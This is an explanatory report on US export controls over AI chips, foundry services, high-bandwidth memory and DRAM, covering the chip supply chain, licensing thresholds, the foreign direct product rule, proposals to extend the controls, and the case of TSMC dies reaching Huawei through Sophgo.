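# Extending semiconductor export controls to foundry services and DRAM

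## What do foundries and memory makers do, and how do US export controls reach them?

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

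Much of the work of making AI chips happens in Taiwan and South Korea. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia, the American market leader, can design its own chip. It then needs a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and DRAM, the working memory used in computers, phones and servers. Controls on foundry services and DRAM would restrict access to both before the chip is finished.

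### One chip, from design to server

Nvidia designs the H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, but owns no chip factories. Its engineers lay out the circuit with specialised software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, to produce a file that fixes the position of about 80 billion transistors. American firms lead at this step. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) described the US positions in chip design and design software as commanding, with Nvidia's hold on AI chips as the main example. China's most important chip designer is Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group behind the Ascend series of AI chips.

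Nvidia sends its design file to TSMC in Taiwan. The file is used to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. TSMC uses the masks to print these patterns onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, one layer at a time, etching away material and depositing new material between layers. This takes hundreds of steps and several months. A wafer holds about sixty H100 dies (individual pieces of patterned silicon), some of which will not work.

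TSMC is the world's largest foundry and keeps its most advanced production in Taiwan, according to The Daily Star's *US limits TSMC chipmaking tool shipments to China* (2025). Samsung of South Korea runs a smaller contract chipmaking business alongside its memory factories. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank analysis of the December 2024 rules, treated the foundry SMIC as more or less the only Chinese firm capable of making AI chips. TSMC and Samsung rely heavily on production machinery from three American suppliers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, as Liu noted. They buy their lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, mainly from ASML in the Netherlands.

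SK Hynix makes the H100's memory in South Korea. It is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a special form of DRAM. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate the world HBM market.

Packaging then joins the processor die to its memory. Many chip designers pay a specialist firm to do this (US rules call such a firm an OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. For the H100, TSMC does the packaging itself with a technique called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which sets the processor and memory side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Finally, electronics manufacturers, mostly Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the packaged chips on boards, typically eight to a server.

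### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and the industry names nodes in nanometres, such as 28, 16/14, 7, 5 and 3. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension of the transistor but is now just a label. Newer nodes pack transistors more densely. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly three times as many transistors into a square millimetre as its 16-nanometre process did, and each transistor uses less energy to switch, so a die of the same size can do more calculations for the same electricity. The H100 belongs to the 5-nanometre generation. To print patterns that fine, foundries use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML sells but may not ship to China. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without them by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, a technique called multipatterning that adds steps and chances for error.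 US rules for foundries set their threshold at the much older 16/14-nanometre node. That technology is about ten years old and is still used in phones, televisions and cars, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) pointed out, so the threshold covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

### Ordinary DRAM and HBM

DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to read and rewrite its contents many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. Ordinary DRAM comes in several types: DDR for servers and PCs, LPDDR for phones and laptops, and GDDR for graphics cards. HBM is made from similar memory dies. The manufacturer stacks them vertically and connects them with metal-filled holes through the silicon (through-silicon vias), and the packaging firm puts the stack right beside the processor.

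High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has more bandwidth than standard memory, meaning it can move more data to and from the processor each second. A standard DDR5 server module has 64 data lines, each running at 4.8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 38 gigabytes per second. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 lines, each running at up to 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of about 819 gigabytes per second, more than twenty times as much. So many lines are practical only because the stack sits millimetres from the processor.

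AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed them. According to CSIS, an expensive processor with too little bandwidth spends much of its time waiting for data. CSIS also cited an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. A Chinese company that can get processor dies but not HBM therefore has a serious problem.

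Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also lead in ordinary DRAM, with China's CXMT as the main challenger. The Korean companies make some of their DRAM in China. SK Hynix made about 35% of its DRAM there in 2025, according to estimates from the research firm Bernstein reported by Liu, and Korean-owned plants in China produced about 10% of the world's DRAM.

### When a sale needs a licence

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, an item may need a licence because of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it.

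The first of these works through the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and a technical description. AI chips are in entry 3A090, where paragraph .a covers the most powerful ones, .b covers a band of weaker ones, and .c covers HBM. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. In principle, an engineer can tell from a chip's specifications whether it falls under 3A090, without knowing who is buying it.

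The main specification is total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each of these is really two operations. Bit length is the precision of the numbers, and the chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any precision. At 16 bits the H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

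2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia's brochures give speeds twice as high because they assume the chip can skip zeros in the data, but TPP excludes that speedup. The newest US rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for some data centres, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. That works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip, matching the figure above.

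Paragraph .a begins at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fall under .a if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, is high enough. BIS added the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) because the previous year's thresholds had been easy to design around. One of those thresholds was the speed of the link between chips, so Nvidia slowed the A100's link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800.

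Nvidia responded to the new thresholds with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just below the 2,400 at which paragraph .b begins for a die of its size. The H20 had far less computing power than the H100 but kept fast HBM, which TPP does not measure and which made it good at running trained AI models. BIS told Nvidia in 2025 that it would need a licence for the H20 anyway. Designers will likewise build up to any numerical threshold BIS sets for memory or foundry orders.

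The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that other customers could receive without one. About 1,100 of the list's roughly 3,400 entries were Chinese in September 2025, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Huawei and SMIC are on the list. CXMT was not on it in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and could still buy American chipmaking equipment.

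Listing companies by name leaves a gap, because names are easy to change. Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a Chinese state-backed consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. BIS tried to close part of this gap in September 2025 by applying the list automatically to subsidiaries in which a listed company holds at least 50%. It suspended that rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

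End-use controls depend on what the buyer plans to do with the product. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created one for supercomputers in China, and the same package barred American firms from knowingly supplying almost anything to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The newest end-use control, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule calls AI "SI", for Super Intelligence, because an executive order changed the official term.

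These controls depend heavily on whether a seller acts "knowingly". Under US rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true, so ignoring warning signs does not excuse a seller. But a seller deceived by a shell company may not have broken any rule. CSIS reported industry accounts of SMIC, Huawei and others buying equipment through shell companies.

The controls also depend on destination, which for AI chips includes where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered. US rules are most concerned with Macau and the arms-embargo group "D:5", which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This report calls them "restricted countries". A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country needs a licence for AI chips wherever in the world it takes delivery. Huawei, for example, cannot avoid the requirement by taking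 delivery through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) traced this requirement to November 2023. BIS later moved part of it into another rule, which it stopped enforcing in May 2025. This made it unclear whether the requirement still applied, until guidance in 2026 confirmed that it did.

BIS attaches a review policy to each control, which guides its decision on whether to grant a licence. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no default answer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory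 bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, fits under both limits. Exporters still needed a licence to sell it to China, but their applications now had a real chance.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The US has clear jurisdiction over goods that leave an American port and over foreign products that contain a large share of American parts (usually more than 25% of the product's value). A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may meet neither condition. The US claims jurisdiction over such a chip through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS has written several versions of the rule for different products and targets, including the "advanced computing" version for AI chips and HBM.

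Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000 and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The analysis goes in four steps.

1. The foundry looks at how it makes the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, meaning the thing that immediately results from using it, as BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) defines the term. It can also apply if the chip comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, testing equipment included. A single etching or inspection machine can be enough, and it does not matter whether the supplier built that machine in California or Malaysia.
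2. It looks at what the chip is. The chip must fall under 3A090 or one of a few related entries. At 10,000 TPP this one does. A washing-machine controller from the same production line would not, and this version of the rule would have no further bearing on it.
3. It looks at where the chip is going. Until January 2025 the chip had to be on its way to one of certain countries, or to a company with its headquarters in a restricted country. In the text that BIS had in force in August 2026, any location worldwide will do. The November 2026 rule keeps that worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
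4. It works out whether it needs a licence. The first three steps only make the chip "subject to" US regulations, and the foundry must then check destination, recipient and end use as an American exporter would. Here the customer is Chinese, so it needs a licence. If the same foundry made the same chip for Nvidia to sell in Germany, the chip would be just as much under US jurisdiction and would normally need none.

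The rule also has a clause on chip designs. If a company from a restricted country uses US software to develop the technology for making a mask, wafer or die for a controlled chip, that technology can come under US rules. The Congressional Research Service reported that observers believed BIS wanted to hinder Chinese designers from sending advanced design files to foundries in places such as Taiwan.

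The same steps apply to memory from South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment for all their chips and HBM is in 3A090.c, so selling HBM to a Chinese company requires a US licence even if no American is involved. Ordinary DRAM may be made on the same machines, but it fails at step 2 because it is not in the entry. A Korean DDR5 module for an unlisted Chinese laptop maker is therefore outside this version of the rule. The version BIS created for Huawei and the one for Chinese supercomputers do cover ordinary DRAM in narrower cases, because they apply to any product of the relevant US technology or equipment, regardless of performance. To control ordinary DRAM across all of China, Washington would need a new list entry and an amendment to the rule, but the legal theory is already in use.

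US officials do not expect much compliance from Chinese firms inside China, CSIS noted. The rule works on companies in allied countries because they could lose American suppliers, customers and bank accounts. These companies include TSMC and the Korean memory makers, which is why foundry services and DRAM look controllable. But BIS has only a few hundred employees for trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on those companies to check their own customers.

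### US controls since 2020

- May 2020: BIS requires foreign manufacturers that use certain US technology, software or equipment to get a licence before they make chips to Huawei's designs.
- October 2022: BIS introduces the first China-wide controls on AI chips, together with controls on chipmaking equipment and on supercomputers.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the AI chip thresholds and extends the licence requirement to companies from restricted countries wherever they operate, from 17 November.
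- December 2024: BIS (2024) adds HBM to the control list and applies new direct product rules to chipmaking equipment.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and for the weights of the most advanced AI models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how foundries and packaging firms must check their customers.
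- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- September 2025: BIS revokes, with effect from the end of the year, the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix had sent US equipment to their plants in China.
- January 2026: BIS opens the way to case-by-case licences for chips such as the H200.
- 19 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to AI chips, tightens the foundry rule and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) listed, its controls on model weights.

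## What would be added to the controls, and why do supporters want it?

Proposals to extend the controls start with foundries that make processors for designers in China, then move to the designers' foreign subsidiaries, packaging, memory and the laws of allied countries. Several that were still proposals in the summer of 2026 took legal force that November.

| What the control covers | Status in December 2026 | Main backers |
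|---|---|---|
| Foundry work for designers in China | In force for advanced logic chips (16/14 nanometres or newer) | BIS, House select committee on China |
| Foundry work for their foreign subsidiaries and front companies | In force, but the foundry has to discover the Chinese owner | Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim, House committee |
| Packaging | Partly in force | BIS; some analysts want more |
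| HBM | In force for newer generations, with gaps | BIS; some analysts want more |
| Ordinary DRAM | No China-wide control on sales | None of the main 2026 bills |
| Matching laws in allied countries | Partly in force, for chipmaking equipment | Sponsors of the MATCH Act (equipment only) |

### Foundry orders and packaging

The 2020 foundry control applied to Huawei's designs, so other Chinese designers could go on ordering from TSMC. TSMC narrowed that opening itself in November 2024. It told mainland customers that it would stop taking orders at 7 nanometres or smaller, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*, after the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC part in a Huawei AI chip. (Huawei had got it through Sophgo, another Chinese designer.)

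The 2025 foundry rule then required foundries to presume that a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) made at 16/14 nanometres or below is an AI chip under 3A090.a. A law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, listed three ways to overcome this presumption. The designer could be "approved" (on a BIS list) or "authorised" (meeting set conditions). Otherwise the foundry, or in some cases a packaging firm, could vouch for the finished chip.

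The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party objected to this vouching in a 2026 report. It pointed out that a chip escaped the presumption if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if it had no HBM and stayed under a separate transistor limit. A Chinese designer could keep a chip just below those limits and still exceed the US performance threshold. The committee wanted BIS to drop both exceptions and vet designers faster.

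In November 2026 BIS closed both routes for designers that are located in China or Chinese-owned, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The change also covers designers from a longer list of countries. No mainland Chinese firm is on the approved list. TSMC now generally limits Chinese designers to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can still apply for a licence, so the change is not a complete ban.

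Foreign subsidiaries were a separate problem. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 covered only their purchases of finished AI chips. Days later Banks, a Republican, and Kim, a Democrat, wrote to the head of BIS that a Chinese-owned company abroad could still order a custom chip from a foundry. They argued that this gap would "substantially undermine every other restriction" unless BIS closed it, The Standard's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* reported. In August John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, raised a narrower concern. He wrote in the committee's *AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes* that it was unclear whether TSMC could send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the 2025 rule. He suggested that BIS either clarify existing guidance or issue a broader new regulation.

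BIS now requires a foundry to get a licence before sending an advanced 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Moolenaar called the November rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule clearly covers a Singapore subsidiary with a declared Chinese parent. A front company that hides its parent is harder to catch, so TSMC's new guidance requires staff to look at a customer's major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even when the customer is in Taiwan, the United States or Europe.

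Packaging firms matter because they can see whether HBM goes beside the die. The 2025 rule put them under the same presumption as foundries. Those on a BIS list could also clear chips quickly for designers in third countries. The United States cut this route back sharply in November to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies abroad. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported worry in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and local packaging firms could lose business. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes going further by putting packaging companies that support Huawei on the Entity List. It also proposes controlling the equipment for hybrid bonding, a newer way of joining stacked memory dies that makes the stack thinner.

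### Memory

Applications to sell advanced HBM to Chinese companies have faced a presumption of denial since December 2024. CSIS reported that officials deliberately kept HBM2, a generation from 2016, available to Chinese buyers who do not use it for AI. The remaining proposals concern enforcement and China's own production. AI Frontiers proposes warning packaging firms about orders designed to let someone strip out the HBM later, and adding CXMT to the Entity List.

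The United States limits China's ability to make ordinary DRAM by restricting chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories that produce it at 18 nanometres or finer. But most sales of the finished memory to China need no licence.

The memory proposal that drew attention in Congress in 2026 would restrict purchases from China. In July Moolenaar and the Democrat George Whitesides asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to stop American companies from buying chips from CXMT and YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips. Apple and others were looking at Chinese suppliers during a worldwide DRAM shortage. *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the two lawmakers also wanted allies to keep Chinese memory out of their supply chains. Their letter, as quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Legisladores pedem que governo Trump proíba compra de chips de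 memória chineses*, also called for wider export controls, to keep Chinese memory makers from catching up with Western ones. A ban on selling ordinary DRAM to China would work against that purpose in one respect, since Chinese buyers would have to order from CXMT instead.

### Matching laws abroad

The foreign direct product rule already reaches TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. Matching laws in Taiwan and South Korea would let those governments inspect records and prosecute offenders at home, which BIS cannot do.

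The main bill on the subject is the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls and extend US jurisdiction if they did not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill covers chipmaking equipment and is aimed mainly at the Netherlands and Japan. It does not cover foundry services or DRAM sales, so a bill for those would have to use the same mechanism. A news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) in July described significant opposition from the technology industry.

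CSIS noted that South Korea might prefer to stay under the American rule rather than adopt a matching one, because a control that Washington imposes carries less risk of Chinese retaliation.

### Why a ban on finished chips leaves a way round

Alibaba had begun to develop its own AI chips by 2024. If Washington blocked every sale of Nvidia's AI chips to Alibaba, but the company could still buy the dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its own chips abroad, it would get AI chips anyway, though later and with somewhat lower performance.

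US law covered such chips before 2025 if they were powerful enough to fall under 3A090, but the controls were hard to apply in practice. A foundry produces a bare die, and the finished chip's performance depends partly on what someone later puts in the package. Foundries also had to work out for themselves who was ordering and who would end up with the product. The presumption in the 2025 rule shifts that burden, so an unclear case now counts against the customer.

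Supporters think foundry services and HBM are easier to police than finished chips because so few companies supply them. An Nvidia server passes through distributors, server makers and freight companies in many countries, and a smuggler needs only one that will cooperate. The select committee described a 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company, ALX Solutions, which allegedly routed at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. By contrast, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM, by AI Frontiers' count, and only a handful of foundries outside China can make a competitive AI processor. The foundries also spend months on an order and employ engineers who can read the design.

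TSMC also has strong commercial reasons to comply. In the third quarter of 2024 it earned 71% of its revenue from North America and 11% from mainland China, so a break with Washington would cost it far more than refusing Chinese orders. But a foundry that wants to comply can still be deceived, and a deceived foundry lets through more chips than a dishonest reseller does, as with Sophgo's order of nearly three million dies.

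### How one scarce part limits output

An AI chip needs all of its parts. If a company has plenty of processor dies and little HBM, the extra dies sit in a warehouse. The number of working chips it can make is:

working chips = yield × the smaller of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

This example uses a chip with two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and a 70% yield, meaning that 70% of assembled chips work. AI Frontiers assumed the same stack count and yield for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The quantities that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

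In one year China's chip designers obtain 2 million logic dies, 1.2 million from foreign foundries and 0.8 million from Chinese ones, and 4 million HBM stacks, 3 million from abroad and 1 million made in China. The dies are enough for 1 million chips, but the stacks are enough for only 500,000. HBM therefore limits production to 500,000 chips, of which 70%, or 350,000, work. The table shows what happens when a control removes all foreign supply of one or both parts.

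| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the HBM allows | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 350,000 |
| No foreign foundry work | 400,000 | 500,000 | 280,000 |
| No foreign HBM | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 87,500 |
| Neither | 400,000 | 125,000 | 87,500 |
| No control, with a stockpile of 8 million stacks | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 700,000 |
| No foreign HBM, with the stockpile | 1,000,000 | 1,125,000 | 700,000 |
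| No foreign foundry work, with the stockpile | 400,000 | 1,500,000 | 280,000 |

Without a stockpile, the foundry ban removes 60% of the dies but cuts output by only 20%, because it leaves 800,000 dies and designers have only enough HBM for 1 million. If foreign foundries still supplied 200,000 of the 1.2 million dies ordered from them, the ban would not reduce output at all. Once foreign HBM is gone, the foundry ban does not reduce output further.

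With the stockpile, logic dies become the scarce part instead of HBM, so the HBM ban changes nothing that year and the foundry ban cuts output by 60%. The HBM ban starts to reduce output when the stockpile runs out.

This delay is a problem for the existing HBM control. AI Frontiers estimated that Huawei and other Chinese firms bought about 13 million Samsung stacks before the control took effect, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. That figure assumes eight stacks per chip and no yield losses. At the commentary's own 70% yield, the stacks would supply about 1.1 million chips, still a large number to be built before the control has its full effect.

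A surplus of either part also carries over to later years. In the first row of the table, designers end the year with a million unused logic dies, which they could quickly turn into finished chips if Chinese memory makers later caught up. A foundry control that doesn't affect output this year can therefore reduce it in a later year.

A lower yield reduces output whichever part is scarce. If yield falls from 70% to 50%, output in the first row falls from 350,000 to 250,000 chips, and output in every other row falls by the same proportion. Denying Chinese designers foreign packaging could have that effect, but only if packaging firms in China do worse work or lack the capacity to take over.

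Designers can also change the amount or type of memory in each chip. Without foreign HBM, using four stacks per chip instead of eight would double output from 87,500 to 175,000 chips, though each chip would have half the memory bandwidth and the total bandwidth would stay the same. A chip that used ordinary DRAM would avoid the HBM limit altogether but would be much slower. This possibility is the best reason for considering controls on ordinary DRAM.

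### What the argument assumes

Supporters point first to the military uses of computing power. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) justified that year's rules by the role of advanced chips in future weapon systems and in AI. In his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department, gave the more specific examples of autonomous weapons and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic systems. He also called advanced chips America's largest single advantage over China in AI. He said the best American AI chips were then five times better than the best Chinese one, and that American companies had far more of them.

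Supporters want to keep the gap between the United States and China wide. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The select committee also argued that HBM and TSMC's advanced packaging are so scarce that every AI chip made for China takes parts from American data centres.

Critics who accept the ban on finished AI chips have little reason to object in principle when BIS stops a foundry from making an equivalent chip to order. They do have some basis for arguing that the rule is too broad, though, since the 16/14-nanometre threshold also covers chips for phones and cars.

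Other critics deny that the shortage will last. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* argued that US controls had encouraged stockpiling of equipment and sped up China's drive to replace foreign technology, led by Huawei and SMIC. McGuire answered that a Chinese factory using only Chinese equipment could probably manage no better than 90 nanometres, a technology from 2004. That is a strong answer if the equipment controls hold. It is weaker support for foundry and HBM controls on their own, because SMIC and CXMT still have the foreign machines they bought.

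Another doubt is whether fewer chips mean weaker AI. The select committee conceded that shortages had not stopped Chinese models from improving, because Chinese developers had learned to build models that need less computing power. The committee attributed part of their success to copying from American models and using restricted Nvidia chips. Even if that is right, it is unclear how much a further shortage would slow them.

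American policy also complicates the case for these controls. Washington now licenses H200 sales to China, and the committee cited reports that more than 400,000 of them could reach leading Chinese AI companies. Those chips come with HBM already attached, so limits on China's own production don't affect them. The committee wants the sales restricted. AI Frontiers suggested that the two policies could be reconciled, because the sales are partly meant to win customers away from Huawei, and Chinese companies are more likely to prefer American chips if HBM controls keep Huawei's supply small.

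The case for extending the controls is weakest for ordinary DRAM. CXMT already makes it in volume, and most of it goes into phones, PCs and servers not used for AI. CSIS listed continued sales of less advanced technology, to protect the revenue of American companies, as one of the three aims of the US controls. Micron sells ordinary DRAM and would be among the companies that lose revenue.

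## How did Huawei get dies made by TSMC?

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die that TSMC had made. The 2020 Huawei control barred TSMC from making such a die for Huawei without a US licence, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Huawei had obtained the die through the chip designer Sophgo. BIS wrote the 2025 foundry rule largely in response to this case.

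### The order

Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. According to the Taipei Times (2024), Micree Zhan co-founded both companies, and Sophgo's website listed research centres in more than ten cities. As a working chip designer, Sophgo was a better cover than a newly registered company would have been. Taiwan's economics ministry called it "an old client" whose relationship with TSMC began before the 2020 restrictions, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

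Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of a Reuters report. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China dated the orders to 2023 and 2024 and described Sophgo as a front company that ordered the wafers as if for its own products. Huawei used one of these dies in each 910B and two in each 910C, the larger chip that followed.

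TechInsights told TSMC what it had found before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department, as Freifeld reported in *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (2024). TSMC stopped shipping to the customer on 11 October.

Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report meant to prove it. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the die found in the teardown matched one Sophgo had ordered. Without that match, the die could have been stock left over from before the ban, which would be consistent with both denials. Reuters could not determine at the time how the die got from Sophgo to Huawei.

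### How many dies

Early estimates of how many wafers Huawei got from TSMC were low. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of advanced wafers through Sophgo and other design firms, which it considered few compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had made for Huawei.

By the following spring the estimates were much higher. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In April 2025 Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies that matched Sophgo's order and had "likely" gone to Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). A week later *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gave SemiAnalysis's revised figures of 2.9 million dies and about $500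 million worth of wafers.

The two SemiAnalysis figures are consistent. CSIS estimated that a wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers. At roughly $10,000 a wafer, a commonly quoted price for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies. About 73% of those dies would have to work to give 2.9 million, which is plausible for a large die on a mature process.

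That only checks the arithmetic. The House committee's $500 million figure comes from SemiAnalysis, so it adds no independent support. "More than 2 million" and "nearly 3 million" are compatible, though the gap between them could be several hundred thousand finished chips.

The sources differ more over how many chips could be made from the dies. CSIS calculated that 2 million dies would make 1 million of the two-die 910C, but reported that only about 75% of these chips survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million dies would make 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, before any losses. At the CSIS survival rate, the 910C figure falls to about 790,000.

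SemiAnalysis also reversed its view of who made most of Huawei's dies. In April 2025 it said that every 910B and 910C examined by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A few samples cannot give the exact share, but they make it unlikely that SMIC was the main supplier at that stage.

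### Which check failed

TSMC needed to know who the dies were for and how powerful they were. It relied on Sophgo for both answers.

TSMC can argue that Sophgo hid the real customer, which matters under the Huawei restrictions because US rules take account of what a seller knew. But that argument does not settle whether TSMC needed a licence to sell these dies to Sophgo itself, which was openly Chinese. Since November 2023 the licence threshold of 4,800 TPP has applied to every buyer in China.

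The Ascend die appears to have been well over that limit. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built from 384 of the 910C, at 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is about 781 trillion per chip and 390 trillion per die:

390 × 16 ≈ 6,250 TPP

A single die exceeded the threshold even before it was packaged with a second one. If Sophgo had stated the die's performance correctly, TSMC would have had to apply for a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused.

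Before 2025, foundries relied on what their customers attested and had great difficulty spotting false claims, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin. BIS gave some of the reasons in its 2025 foundry rule. A contract may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's confidential design file, and even a foundry that can read the file may struggle to work out the chip's performance from it. A foundry that delivers bare dies also does not see what someone later packages with them.

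In October 2023, BIS had told foundries, in a warning sign called Red Flag 19, to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about performance. The Ascend die probably had fewer transistors than that. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes on a 7-nanometre process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, the 666-square-millimetre Ascend die would have about 44 billion. Huawei's design may be more or less dense, so this is only an estimate, but BIS acknowledged in the 2025 rule that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance threshold. The finished 910C, with two dies and HBM, would have met the criteria for investigation, but a foundry that saw only the bare die would have had no clear warning.

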